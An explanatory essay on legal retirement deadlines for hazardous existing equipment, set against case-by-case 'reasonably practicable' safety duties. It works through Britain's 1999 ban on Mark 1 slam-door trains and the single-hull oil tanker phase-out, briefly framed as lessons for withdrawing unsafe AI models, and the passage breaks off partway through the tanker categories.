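# Fixed retirement deadlines for hazardous existing equipment, and what they suggest for withdrawing unsafe AI models

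## How a retirement deadline differs from a case-by-case safety duty

A retirement deadline is a legal date after which nobody may use existing equipment of a given type unless its owner has upgraded it as the rule specifies. Governments have set such dates for old passenger trains in Britain and for single-hull oil tankers worldwide. Safety law more often leaves old equipment in service and requires each owner to make whatever improvements are reasonable in their case. The choice between the two approaches now also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers already withdraw older AI models on announced dates, and a regulator might want to set the date for an unsafe one.

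Suppose two warehouses each have an old goods lift whose doors can open while the platform is on another floor. The first owner has a general duty of safety. If an inspector asks for an interlock, a device that holds the doors shut until the platform arrives, the owner can argue that fitting one would cost far too much for the danger it removes. If the figures support this, the owner can lawfully keep running the lift. The second owner faces a rule that bans lifts without interlocks from 1 January 2030. If she runs hers without one from then on, she commits an offence, and she cannot defend herself by showing that the lift is rarely used or that an interlock would cost too much.

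### The general duty and its test

In Britain the general duty comes from the *Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974*, which requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". A companion duty protects members of the public whom the business puts at risk. The Court of Appeal had already settled the meaning of "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. It held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The test deliberately favours safety, so a measure is still compulsory when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk.

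The fullest official account of this reasoning is *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety. In most cases, inspectors compare what they find with established good practice instead of doing calculations, on the working assumption that whoever adopted the practice struck the right balance at the time. They use calculation mainly for large investments where no good practice exists, which can easily include an expensive retrofit (fitting a safety measure to equipment built without it).

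To weigh the cost of a safety measure against the risk it reduces, officials use the value of preventing a fatality, the sum that official appraisals assign to one statistical death avoided. This sum reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not the worth of anyone's life. If 100,000 people would pay an average of £10 each to cut their own chance of death by one in 100,000, they would pay £1 million in total and could expect one fewer death among them. HSE took the value as about £1 million in 2001, and twice that for deaths from cancer. A ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament, gave £1.14 million in 2000 prices for both road and rail schemes. The transport department derived that figure from research into what people would pay for safer roads, and raised it every year with inflation and economic growth.

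HSE has never published a formula for how much disproportion counts as gross, but its directorate for hazardous installations gave inspectors rough figures in *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*. "As low as reasonably practicable" is another name for the same test. The inspector divides the cost of preventing one death by the value of preventing a fatality. Where the risk is already close to negligible, which HSE puts at about a one-in-a-million chance of death a year, the ratio must be at least 1 and possibly 2 before the owner can refuse the measure. At the edge of what HSE considers intolerable, about one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 for the public, it must be at least 10. Between those levels, inspectors use their judgement. HSE disregards the size and finances of the business so that competitors face the same demands.

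Here is the first warehouse again, with invented numbers. Twenty people work around the lift, and each runs a one-in-20,000 chance a year of dying in an accident with it. The interlock would remove that risk entirely, it costs £80,000, and the lift has 20 years of service left. Leaving out injuries and any discounting of future years:

- deaths avoided: 20 people × 1/20,000 a year × 20 years = 0.02
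- value of that benefit: 0.02 × £1,000,000 = £20,000
- cost divided by benefit: £80,000 ÷ £20,000 = 4

If the inspector judges that, for a risk of this size, a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at five times the benefit, the owner must fit the interlock, which costs four times its appraised benefit.

The outcome in that case depends on the word "gross", which is under challenge. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, cites the judgment in *Quantum v Baker*, which called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, from an independent inquiry led by the economist John Fingleton, recommended asking instead what is proportionate to the level of risk. If "proportionate" came to mean a cost roughly equal to the benefit, the warehouse owner would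 not have to fit the interlock.

Ministers have taken up the idea for the nuclear industry. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, the UK government undertook to define gross disproportion in legislation for nuclear employers, to consult by that summer, and to leave HSE's framework for other sectors unchanged. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that official clarifications of how to define nuclear risk were more than 90 days late. HSE is reviewing the 2001 guidelines for its inspectors and has archived the old version. It is also turning the framework in *Reducing risks, protecting people* into web pages, and stated in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles. The 2001 text is therefore still a sound guide to the test outside the nuclear industry.

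### Why old equipment gets easier terms

The same test can require less of existing equipment than of new equipment, because retrofitting a feature usually costs more than designing it in from the start, and fewer years remain in which anyone benefits. HSE accepts that a measure may be good practice on every new plant and still not be reasonably practicable on an old one.

If the warehouse lift had five years of service left instead of 20, the benefit of the interlock would drop to £5,000. The ratio of cost to benefit would rise to 16, and the owner would win the argument against fitting it. On a new lift with 40 years of service ahead, an interlock included in the design would cost £10,000 and bring a benefit of £40,000, so it would clearly be justified.

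The weakness is that the five years are a projection, usually made by the owner. If the lift is still running ten years later, the owner may have twice relied on a projection that proved too short. Owners must keep reviewing their precautions as technology and knowledge advance, but each review can start from a new five-year projection. A retirement deadline does not depend on the owner's projection. The lift without an interlock has until 2030, and everyone can plan for that date.

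Lawyers call it grandfathering when equipment or products that predate a rule may continue without meeting it. In its pure form, the exemption is permanent. The general duty can still require an upgrade when the figures justify one, and a retirement deadline allows grandfathering only until a set date. There is an economic case for grandfathering. HSE advises planners against most new housing near a major chemical plant where a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the limit it suggests for risks imposed on the public generally. HSE reasons that refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with making existing ones safe.

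### Forms of deadline

Some deadlines require owners to withdraw equipment even if it could be modified. Others let the owner choose between upgrading and withdrawing it, as the British rule on Mark 1 slam-door trains did. HSE describes two bans on hazardous substances that illustrate the difference. Regulations of 1967 banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, for any purpose, because workers' exposure to it was so difficult to control. The rule for pottery bans glazes unless they are "leadless" or "low solubility", terms that the regulations define. Manufacturers had by then developed glazes that released far less lead, so the regulations could define a safe version. An upgrade-or-withdraw deadline likewise needs a known fix, described precisely enough that an inspector can check whether a given machine has it.

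Deadlines also differ in how the law sets the date. The simplest method is one calendar date for the whole class. An age limit gives each item a set number of years from manufacture, so the oldest go first and the class shrinks gradually. The timetable for single-hull tankers combined the two. Where the stock is very large, as with the iron gas mains under British streets, replacement takes decades, so the regulator sets a long programme with yearly targets. The operator breaches the programme by replacing too little in a year. Using a particular old pipe in the meantime is not in itself a breach, as it would be under a ban.

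A retirement deadline differs from an order against one dangerous item. Under the 1974 Act, an inspector can serve a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that the inspector believes carries a risk of serious injury, or an improvement notice, which gives someone a stated time to put right a breach of the law. Like a retirement deadline, an improvement notice sets a date, but that date follows from a breach that the inspector believes has happened at one place, and the recipient can appeal to a tribunal. A retirement deadline needs no finding about the individual machine, so a well-maintained lift has to stop on the same day as a badly maintained one.

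A product recall normally begins with a defect, something that falls short of what the maker promised or the law required, and the maker usually pays for the repair, replacement or refund. Legacy equipment, meaning equipment already in use when a stricter requirement is introduced, may have met every rule in force when it was built and may work as designed. The requirement has changed, and the owner generally pays to meet it.

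### What a deadline changes in law

In Britain, the owner already carries the burden of proof under a case-by-case safety duty, so a deadline does not shift it from the regulator. Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires an accused who relies on reasonable practicability to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In 1975, an MP asked the government to put that burden on the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have had to consider what precautions were practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975).

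A deadline can remove the question of whether an upgrade is worth its cost. HSE explains that safety legislation may be absolute or may be qualified by words such as "reasonably practicable", which give the owner a defence. If a deadline omits such words, the prosecution has to show that the equipment belongs to the banned class, that it lacked the required upgrade, and that the accused used it after the date. Evidence that the upgrade was poor value then has no bearing on guilt. Cost can matter only if the rule itself provides for it, for instance by letting the regulator grant exemptions.

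A fixed deadline still requires someone to weigh cost, but earlier and for the whole class of equipment at once. HSE prepares a cost-benefit analysis when it proposes major new requirements, and treats the result as one input among several. The final decision may also reflect politics and fairness, so a rule's cost per death prevented can differ greatly from the official value. Under the case-by-case test, HSE expects owners to look at individual locations, because a measure that costs too much across an entire system may still be reasonable where the risk is unusually high or the work unusually cheap. A single deadline for every lift ignores these differences, so the owner of a lift used once a month pays as much as the owner of one in constant use.

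For reasons like these, HSE puts specific, prescriptive rules near the end of its list of options, after general duties, guidance, approved codes of practice, and regulations that set a goal but leave the method open. Outright bans are even rarer. HSE considers prescriptive rules justified where, among other things, an industry needs to make a large improvement in a practice known to be bad, competitors should all have to meet the same requirement, or inspectors and owners have too much discretion.

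Public concern can also justify a rule. When HSE judges one owner's precautions, it gives extra weight to accidents that could kill many people at once, but it leaves out wider public concern, which it considers when making regulations. A rule can therefore require more than any owner's own calculation would support. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government consulted on licensing commercial providers of adventure activities. The consultation document said that the historic risk of death was low and that formal licensing was normally reserved for things like explosives and nuclear installations. The public still wanted licensing, and the regulations came into force in April 1996.

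## Why Britain set a date for its slam-door trains

After a crash at Clapham Junction killed 35 people in 1988, British Rail, the state-owned railway, considered strengthening its old Mark 1 coaches and concluded that the work was not reasonably practicable. The safety inspectors agreed. In 1999 the government set a date after which the coaches would be banned, under a rule that gave operators no defence based on cost.

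### Two hazards in one design

Mark 1 is the railway industry's name for a family of passenger vehicles built mainly in the 1960s and 1970s. HSE's *Train protection systems and Mark I rolling stock*, the official guidance on the ban, describes a relatively weak body on a strong steel underframe, the structure beneath the floor. In a collision, one coach's underframe could ride over the next coach's and cut into the passenger space above it, which engineers call overriding. The Mark 1 design had no feature to make overriding less likely, and the weak body made the consequences worse. In later coaches, the floor, sides and roof form a strong tube that resists crushing far better.

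The doors were a separate danger. On a typical commuter train, every bay of seats had its own hinged door, which passengers opened and slammed shut themselves. They could open it while the train was moving, and the crew could not lock all the doors at once. Some passengers fell out, and doors that swung open as a train drew into a station hit people on the platform.

According to HSE's consultation before the ban, about 2,300 Mark 1 vehicles were in passenger service on the main network, most of them dating from 1959 to 1974. Thornton (2023), a High Court judge, later summarised the consultation's figures in *West Coast Railway Company Ltd v Office of Rail and Road*. Connex South Eastern, Connex South Central and South West Trains ran most of the vehicles, and all three companies carried commuters into London.

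In the early 1990s, falls from slam doors killed about 18 people a year across the railway. Engineers then fitted all InterCity long-distance trains with central locking, which lets one member of staff lock every door from a single control, and deaths dropped to about three a year. Other changes may have helped, but such a large drop after a measure aimed at this kind of accident is strong evidence that locking worked. Most of the vehicles still without central locking were Mark 1s, so the consultation expected little further improvement until operators fitted locks to them or withdrew them.

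### Clapham Junction and Cannon Street

On the morning of 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train from Poole ran into the back of a stationary train near Clapham Junction in south London, then veered to the right and struck an empty train coming the other way. The public inquiry's report, *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), recorded 35 deaths and nearly 500 injuries, 69 of them serious. Everyone who died had been in the front two coaches of the Poole train.

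Faulty signal wiring caused the crash. During work on the signals, staff disconnected an old wire at only one end and left that end loose. It touched a terminal and fed current around the relay that should have registered a train on the line ahead, so the signal did not turn red. The coaches' construction could affect how many people survived, although their age played no part in causing the crash. One of Hidden's expert assessors, the engineer Alan Wells, examined the wreckage for structural lessons, and did the same after two more fatal crashes in March 1989.

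In response to the inquiry's recommendation 55, British Rail researched what it would take to strengthen Mark 1 vehicles that had eight or more years of service left. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1995), British Rail finished the research by April 1991 and found that very few vehicles in four classes, which were running in Kent in 1995, were likely to last another eight years. It concluded that structural changes were not reasonably practicable for those classes or the rest of the Mark 1 fleet, and HSE's railway inspectorate agreed.

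British Rail's argument was that the coaches had too little life left to justify the work, and the owner of the old warehouse lift could argue the same. The eight years over which British Rail had judged whether strengthening was worthwhile ended in April 1999. That summer the trade magazine Railway Gazette counted 1,950 Mark 1 coaches still in the national fleet. The total covers every type of Mark 1, so it does not prove British Rail wrong about the four classes. But British Rail had decided against strengthening any type, and a large part of the fleet outlasted the eight years.

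The second major accident happened on 8 January 1991, while that research was under way. A ten-coach train from Sevenoaks hit the buffers at Cannon Street, a terminus in the City of London. Two passengers who gave evidence guessed the speed at between 5 and 12 miles an hour, but two people died and 542 were injured, and the fifth coach partly overrode the sixth. The minister asked the inspector in charge, A. Cooksey, to consider what part the train's age and construction had played.

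In HSE's *A report of the collision that occurred on 8 January 1991* (1992), Cooksey distinguished the age of the train from the age of its design. The railway had maintained the train properly, and he did not believe that a coach becomes unsafe merely because it is old. But he found that the outdated design had made the injuries more numerous and more severe. He attributed the overriding, in which one coach rides up over another, to the single central buffer between the coaches and to their weak bodies. Some of the coaches had been built to Mark 1 standards and others rebuilt from earlier vehicles, and he considered the even older Southern Railway type of body weaker than the Mark 1 type.

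He also concluded that modifying the existing coaches could not correct these weaknesses. British Rail had already decided to replace the class of train involved. He recommended that it do so "as quickly as possible and without further delay", starting with the Southern Railway vehicles, but he did not propose a date.

### What the 1999 regulations banned

John Prescott, the Deputy Prime Minister, signed *The Railway Safety Regulations 1999* on 30 July 1999. Regulation 4 dealt with crash strength and regulation 5 with doors.

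For the purposes of regulation 4, a vehicle is Mark 1 if its underframe provides its own lengthwise strength and its passenger compartment relies mainly on the underframe for that strength. The definition contains no build date, class number or maker's name, so it covers some historic vehicles that are older than anything the industry calls Mark 1. It excludes vehicles with an old underframe and a new, crash-resistant body, because the new body has strength of its own. HSE's guidance confirmed that these "rebodied" vehicles could run without a time limit.

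The ban began on 1 January 2003. A Mark 1 vehicle could run for two more years if its owner had fitted interlocking devices to prevent overriding, in which one vehicle's underframe climbs over another's in a collision. Where prevention was not practicable, the devices had to limit overriding as far as practicable. HSE interpreted this as requiring the most effective device available, then the "cup and cone", a set of fittings that lock the ends of vehicles together.

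Regulation 5 took effect on 1 January 2005. It banned any train with hinged passenger doors unless staff could lock them centrally. This reached beyond the Mark 1 fleet: Railway Gazette counted about 350 coaches of the sturdier Mark 2 design that would need locks or have to go. Together, the two regulations gave owners these choices:

| Vehicle | Last day of ordinary passenger service |
|---|---|
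| Mark 1, unmodified | 31 December 2002 |
| Mark 1 with anti-override devices | 31 December 2004 |
| Mark 1 underframe with a new crash-resistant body | No limit, provided that any hinged doors have central locking from 2005 |
| Other coach with hinged doors and no central locking | 31 December 2004 |

Neither ban covered trains without fare-paying passengers or lines where no train may exceed 25 miles an hour, which excluded most heritage railways. Regulation 4 also left out London Underground and three other urban networks, and regulation 6 let HSE grant exemptions.

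Both bans prohibited the train operator from running a banned vehicle and the "infrastructure controller", whoever controlled the track, from permitting it to run. On the main network that was Railtrack, the company that took over the tracks when the government privatised British Rail in the 1990s. An operator willing to risk prosecution would therefore also have needed Railtrack to break the law. The regulations placed no duty on the leasing companies that owned the trains, but once the ban began they could no longer rent out a Mark 1 for ordinary service.

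Regulation 3, which required equipment to brake a train automatically if it passed a red signal or approached one too fast, made allowance for cost. It demanded the most complete system only where it was "reasonably practicable" to install it, and accepted a simpler one elsewhere. The bans on Mark 1 vehicles and hinged doors contain no such phrase. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) took over rail safety from HSE in 2006. In 2020, as the judge Thornton records, its position on central locking was that reasonable practicability does not qualify the 1999 regulations.

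Lord Macdonald, a transport minister, told the House of Lords that the industry still had a general duty to reduce risks as far as was reasonably practicable (Hansard, 1999). Until the ban began, an operator could therefore have to take a precaution that the new regulations did not mention.

### Why a rule instead of another review

By 1998, two of the Clapham inquiry's recommendations, strengthening Mark 1 coaches and installing automatic train protection, had failed the case-by-case test. Automatic train protection continuously monitors a train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) describes how the transport minister rejected it in March 1995, after HSE advised that installing it across the network would not be reasonably practicable and that other safety spending would save more lives for the money.

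The Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE and proposed regulations to ministers, published its draft in May 1998. According to Railway Gazette, its chairman, Frank Davies, said that new regulations were "the only way that progress to a reasonable timescale can be assured", and also appealed to what the public expected and deserved. His argument was about the pace of change, and he did not claim that operators were breaking their existing duty.

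ORR's *Revising Railway Safety Regulations* (2014), written 15 years later, gives the fullest explanation of the slow pace. ORR says that operators had little market incentive to improve safety in these ways, and that the high cost of leasing trains discouraged them from replacing old ones. New trains meant higher rent, and few commuters could switch to a competitor if an operator kept its old ones. ORR adds that the government deliberately put the rolling-stock bans and the braking requirement in one set of regulations, because new trains could come with the braking equipment already installed.

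ORR enforced the rule and wrote with hindsight, so its account might favour regulation. But the earlier record supports it on the main point. British Rail, the inspectorate and ministers had all considered the trains after Clapham, and none had set a date for withdrawing the last Mark 1.

The date changed while the regulations were being drafted. According to Railway Gazette, the draft of May 1998 required owners to withdraw Mark 1 vehicles by 1 January 2003 unless they fitted both anti-override devices and central door locking. Later that year, HSE tested the cup and cone in a reconstruction of the Clapham crash, running a train into a stationary carriage at 35 miles an hour. The chief inspector of railways, Vic Coleman, called the device a relatively inexpensive alternative to a new body or a new train. In December, Philip Thornton (1998) reported in the *Independent* article *End in sight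 for slam-door rail carriages* that HSE now wanted modification or replacement by 2003 and the removal of all Mark 1 stock by 2007, and that train companies would get longer to install door locks.

In July 1999 the government announced that all Mark 1 trains would go by the end of 2004 (Hansard, 1999). A 2007 limit could have let them run more than two years longer. The preamble to the regulations states that the minister had modified the Commission's proposals. It does not list the changes, but the earlier end date was probably one of them.

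Bringing the end date forward also meant that the final ban on modified Mark 1s fell on the same day as the ban on doors without central locking, so nobody had any reason under the regulations to fit central locking to a Mark 1. Passengers would keep opening the doors themselves until the vehicles left service.

Critics were impatient even after the dates were set in law. On 6 October 1999, the day after a collision near Paddington station, Davison (1999) complained in the *Independent* article *Paddington Train Disaster* that demands to withdraw slam-door carriages had "come to little". Ministers had made the regulations ten weeks earlier, but the first ban was still more than three years away.

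### What each prevented death would have cost

Railway Gazette's report of May 1998 contains most of the figures needed to test the proposal. Fitting anti-override devices and central locking to the fleet would cost £30 million to £40 million. HSE expected the weakness of Mark 1 vehicles in crashes to cause one death a year, and falls from slam doors were causing two to four. Railtrack normally spent up to £0.95 million to prevent a death, and up to £2.65 million when the risk was close to intolerable.

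The calculation below is an illustration, not an official estimate. It assumes that the two measures would prevent all of these deaths, three to five a year, and it leaves out injuries, maintenance and any discounting of future years. If the modified trains ran for two more years:

- deaths avoided: 3 to 5 a year × 2 years = 6 to 10
- lowest cost per death: £30 million ÷ 10 = £3 million
- highest cost per death: £40 million ÷ 6 = £6.7 million

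If the trains ran for eight more years, the same retrofit spending would prevent 24 to 40 deaths, at £0.75 million to £1.7 million each. This is well below Railtrack's upper ceiling of £2.65 million, which the retrofit would exceed if the trains ran for only two years. With the middle values of £35 million and four deaths prevented a year, the retrofit would meet that ceiling if the trains ran for about three years and four months, and the ordinary £0.95 million benchmark if they ran for just over nine years.

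Railway Gazette stated that the modifications exceeded the higher ceiling. This matches the two-year result but not the eight-year one, so it presumably assumed a short remaining life, a smaller benefit or both. A smaller benefit is plausible because HSE expected the new automatic braking system to halve the risk of collisions and derailments, leaving fewer crashes in which an anti-override device could save anyone.

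The regulations as made required only the anti-override device for the two extra years, so we need to separate its cost from that of the locks. The *Independent* reported a cost of £10,000 a carriage for about 2,000 carriages, which comes to £20 million, though it printed £200 million. Subtracting £20 million from the earlier estimate leaves £10 million to £20 million for door locking. This split is rough because the two estimates are seven months apart.

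| Retrofit | Deaths avoided a year | Cost per death over two years | Cost per death over eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures, £30–40 million | 3 to 5 | £3.0–6.7 million | £0.75–1.7 million |
| Anti-override device, £20 million | 1 | £10 million | £2.5 million |
| Central door locking, £10–20 million | 2 to 4 | £1.25–5 million | £0.3–1.25 million |

On these figures, the device that the regulations required for the extra two years was much worse value than the locks they did not require until 2005. The device would have cost £5 million per death prevented if modified vehicles had been able to run for four years, until the start of 2007. The end date limited them to two years, which doubled the cost to £10 million.

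Railway Gazette reached a similar view when the final text appeared in August 1999. It found it "barely conceivable" that anyone could justify the device financially for two years of use. It also pointed out that many of the coaches would be running only in the rush hour by 2003, which would reduce the benefit but not the cost. In its opinion, the inspectorate had stopped pretending that the rule met the usual benchmark, which the magazine put at around £2 million per life saved.

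HSE's chief executive, Jenny Bacon, had answered this kind of criticism the year before by saying, "we are not working to any figure per life saved." That fitted HSE's usual approach to new regulations, but HSE did have a figure. The government prepared a regulatory impact assessment for the 1999 regulations and placed copies in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament. HSE later told ministers that its assessment of the automatic braking system had valued each prevented death at £2.65 million (Hansard, 2002). By 2002 HSE no longer encouraged the railway to go above the £1.14 million used for roads. Against that lower benchmark, the anti-override device would have been poor value even over eight years.

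The strongest published evidence on the economics covers the braking system but not the withdrawal of the trains. Evans, a transport economist at Imperial College London, estimates that over 20 years the system would bring £99 million of safety benefits for £550 million of costs, or 18 pence for every pound spent. He argues that by passing specific regulations for both measures, Parliament "sidestepped" the question of whether they were reasonably practicable, and in effect gave the lives concerned a higher value than the official one.

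Evans traces such decisions to a belief that railways should prevent every accident they can. Once a remedy exists, a minister who rejects it risks being blamed for the next crash, however expensive the remedy. The victims of a train crash are also entirely innocent, which adds to the pressure. Davies's appeal to public expectation fits this explanation, but research that Evans cites gives it only limited support. Economists found that people valued preventing rail and road deaths about equally, both before and after the Paddington collision.

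The illustration covers only the interim retrofit, so it does not show whether the ban as a whole was worth its cost. ORR says the regulations were meant to drive a programme of new trains. An unattractive retrofit would have helped, by giving operators more reason to order replacements. Replacement cost more than modification, but it also gave passengers newer trains, so attributing the whole cost to safety would overstate the cost per life saved.

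### Replacing the fleet

The plan depended on companies ordering hundreds of vehicles quickly, and the structure of the privatised railway made that difficult. Operators held franchises, contracts to run trains in one area for a set number of years. Railway Gazette calculated that about 1,300 of the remaining 1,950 Mark 1 coaches would have to go earlier than planned. These were all electric and belonged to two operators whose franchises would have only weeks left on 31 December 2002, the last day for unmodified vehicles. Neither company could expect to run trains on the line for most of a new train's life. In August 1999 nobody had agreed how to handle this, and the magazine warned that replacements would arrive too late unless someone ordered them immediately.

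The Strategic Rail Authority, the public body that then planned the railway and awarded franchises, eventually led an industry-wide programme to remove the trains by 31 December 2004. In a later review, ORR credited the 1999 regulations with changing what franchise agreements required of rolling stock. The legal deadline applied to every franchise bidder, so a company could no longer undercut competitors by planning to keep its Mark 1s.

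The next obstacle was electricity supply. The coaches drew current from a third rail beside the track, and their replacements needed more power than the network in South London could deliver. In April 2003 the transport minister John Spellar told Parliament that Railtrack, which was responsible for the supply, had failed to ensure it was adequate (Hansard, 2003). As a result, around 300 to 350 old vehicles might have to stay in service after December 2004. The Strategic Rail Authority hoped to remove them in the spring of 2005.

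Between 15 and 18 per cent of the 1,950 coaches in service when ministers made the regulations were expected to overrun the deadline. Withdrawing them took longer than the Authority had hoped. ORR's current page, *Mark 1 rolling stock*, states that the fleet had left the network by the end of November 2005, whereas its 2014 review dates full compliance on the main line to December. Ordinary Mark 1 services therefore ended about 11 or 12 months after the final date in the regulations, and almost 17 years after the Clapham crash.

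## How the timetable for single-hull tankers was set and twice shortened

Unlike Britain's slam-door trains, which ran on one national network under one safety regulator, oil tankers sail under dozens of flags. In the late 1990s about 3,000 of them had only a single layer of steel between their cargo and the sea. Governments had agreed the first worldwide timetable for retiring these ships in 1992, which would have let the last of them trade until 2026. After two old tankers broke up off France and Spain, governments moved the main end date to 2015 and then to 2010.

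### What a second hull can and cannot do

A double-hull tanker has a second wall of steel between its outer shell and its cargo tanks. The space between the two carries sea water when the ship sails without cargo, to keep it stable, and stays empty when the ship carries oil. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, made the design compulsory for new tankers. IMO's *Resolution MEPC.52(32)* (1992) fixes the size of the gap. For tankers of 5,000 tonnes deadweight or more, the gap at the sides, in metres, must be at least:

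- 0.5 + deadweight ÷ 20,000

The required gap between the two hulls at the ship's sides ranges from 1 to 2 metres, depending on deadweight, the weight of cargo, fuel and stores that the ship can carry. A 20,000-tonne tanker needs 1.5 metres, and every tanker of 30,000 tonnes or more needs 2 metres. Under the cargo tanks, the required gap is a fifteenth of the ship's breadth, within the same limits.

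If a rock cuts a metre into a large double-hull tanker, water floods the empty space between the hulls and the oil stays in its tank. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), an American study of the early rules, explains that much of the damage that would spill oil from a single-hull tanker never reaches the cargo tanks of a double-hull one. The committee estimated how much oil each design would release in a range of possible collisions and groundings, and weighted the results by likelihood. It found that a well-designed double hull significantly reduced the expected loss of oil.

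Some double hulls were not well designed. According to the study's *Executive Summary*, published by National Academies Press, double-hull tankers with a single tank across their width would lose about twice as much oil on average as those with a lengthwise wall through the tanks. In the most extreme accidents, they did worse than single-hull tankers. Some could also become unstable while loading. More than half of the double-hull tankers under 160,000 tonnes then in service had this layout, and they complied fully with the rules, which regulators had originally developed for single hulls.

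A violent collision can also break through both walls of a double hull. In March 2001 the tanker *Baltic Carrier* collided with a bulk carrier south of Denmark and spilled about 1,900 tonnes of oil. The tanker was reportedly new and double-hulled, according to CORDIS's *Another accident at sea underlines the need for further safeguards*.

A second hull can help in a collision or grounding, but not when a corroded ship breaks in two, because the break runs through both the inner and outer walls and opens the tanks. IMO's rule for existing tankers originally had "collision or stranding" in its title. ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026), from a non-profit body that advises on spills, lists 480 spills of more than 700 tonnes since 1970. Collisions and groundings caused 294 of them, and hull failure caused 60. However, the two wrecks that led governments to shorten the timetable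 were both structural failures.

### The American law of 1990

In 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 37,000 tonnes of oil in Prince William Sound, Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required double hulls on new tankers and gave existing ones an age limit and an end date. Under the current rule, in govinfo's *Title 46—Shipping*, a tanker of at least 30,000 gross tons (a measure of a ship's volume) must leave American waters at 23 years old if it has a single hull, or at 28 if it has a double bottom or double sides. The rule also barred single-hull tankers of any age after 1 January 2010, and tankers with only a double bottom or double sides after 1 January 2015.

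The Act contained a large exemption. Its original text, reproduced by the National Academies, let single-hull ships keep unloading until 2015 at licensed deepwater ports, or into other vessels in approved zones more than 60 miles offshore. Few small tankers could do this economically, but the largest could. The 1998 study concluded that the exemption, combined with a special way of loading described below, had "virtually nullified" the age limit for suitable tankers of 150,000 tonnes or more.

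Congress also wanted precautions on single-hull ships while they remained in service, and gave officials 12 months to write the rules. Officials issued the final rules in July 1996 and January 1997, about five years late.

The Act applied only in American waters. An owner whose ship had become too old for the United States could still use it to carry oil elsewhere, and only an international rule could prevent that.

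### The first worldwide timetable

IMO adopted its rule on 6 March 1992, as an amendment to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Regulation 13F required a double hull, or an approved equivalent, on tankers ordered from 6 July 1993 or delivered from 6 July 1996. Regulation 13G dealt with legacy ships and took effect in July 1995. (They are now regulations 19 and 20.)

To amend the treaty, IMO's environment committee adopts a text and sets a date on which governments will count as having accepted it. The amendment then comes into force unless a third of the member states, or states with half of the world's merchant tonnage, object before that date. Without this procedure, IMO could hardly have revised the timetable twice in under three years.

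Regulation 13G set different age limits for tankers depending on their ballast tanks. Most tankers delivered after 1 June 1982 had tanks reserved for sea water and placed where a collision or grounding was most likely to damage the ship. These tankers could trade until they were 30 years old. Ships without such protection had to convert to a double hull or retire at 25, unless they took one of two measures that let them trade until 30. The owner could keep oil out of enough side or bottom spaces to shield at least 30 per cent of the ship's sides or bottom along its cargo tanks. Alternatively, the crew could use hydrostatically balanced loading, which means filling the tanks only to the level at which the oil presses down on the ship's bottom no harder than the sea presses up. If a rock then holes the bottom, water tends to flow in instead of oil flowing out.

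A single-hull tanker delivered just before July 1996 could therefore have traded until the summer of 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Maritime Safety* (2001), a draft of Europe's own rule, gives 2026 as the final year for the newer type and 2007 or 2012 for the older type. Crude carriers under 20,000 tonnes and product carriers under 30,000 tonnes had no deadline.

IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers* says the timetable was long because the world's shipyards had limited capacity and converting every single-hull tanker at once would have caused immense disruption to trade and industry. The American study partly supports this. In 1998 its committee found more than enough shipyard capacity to build the double-hull tankers the world would need, but it assumed the existing timetable, which spread orders over many years. The committee considered freight rates the more immediate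 obstacle, because they were too low to cover the cost of building and running the new ships.

It also expected owners to scrap many tankers before their legal dates, as they always had. The 1992 timetable would not have shortened those ships' working lives. It mattered most to owners who hoped to keep a ship running after it was 25 or 30 years old.

### *Erika* and the revision of 2001

On 12 December 1999 the *Erika*, a 25-year-old single-hull tanker carrying about 30,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, broke in two off Brittany. More than 10,000 tonnes spilled, polluting about 400 kilometres of coast. Within four months the European Commission's *On the Safety of the Seaborne Oil Trade* (2000) proposed banning single-hull tankers from European ports on a timetable like the American one, with deadlines of 2005, 2010 and 2015 depending on the ship's size.

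The Commission's evidence was mainly about age. Of the 77 tankers lost between January 1992 and March 1999, 60 were more than 20 years old, but ships of that age made up only 41 per cent of the tanker fleet in 1999. Losses over the period equalled about 2 per cent of the older tankers in the 1999 fleet and 0.4 per cent of the younger ones. This comparison is rough because the fleet changed over those seven years, but those changes could not explain a fivefold difference. The figures support retiring old ships sooner, but they are much weaker evidence for double hulls. The Commission acknowledged that several tankers that ran aground and caused major pollution in Europe were comparatively young.

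IMO at first disputed that its rules were at fault. Its spokesperson blamed inspections that had failed to find the *Erika*'s defects, according to *European Commission sets the stage for tighter control of oil tankers*, by the environmental news service edie. French and Maltese investigators later attributed the ship's failure to age, corrosion, poor maintenance and inadequate surveys, according to IMO's *Tanker safety*. Their findings support IMO's complaint about inspections. They also suggest why governments might prefer a fixed retirement date, which would remove ships like the *Erika* even if inspectors kept missing their defects.

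In April 2001 IMO's members agreed a shorter timetable. IMO's *Amendments to the Annex of the Protocol of 1978* divides single-hull tankers into three categories:

- Category 1: crude carriers of 20,000 tonnes or more, and product carriers of 30,000 or more, without the protected ballast tanks. Ships carrying heavy products such as fuel oil count from 20,000 tonnes.
- Category 2: ships of the same sizes that do have protected ballast tanks.
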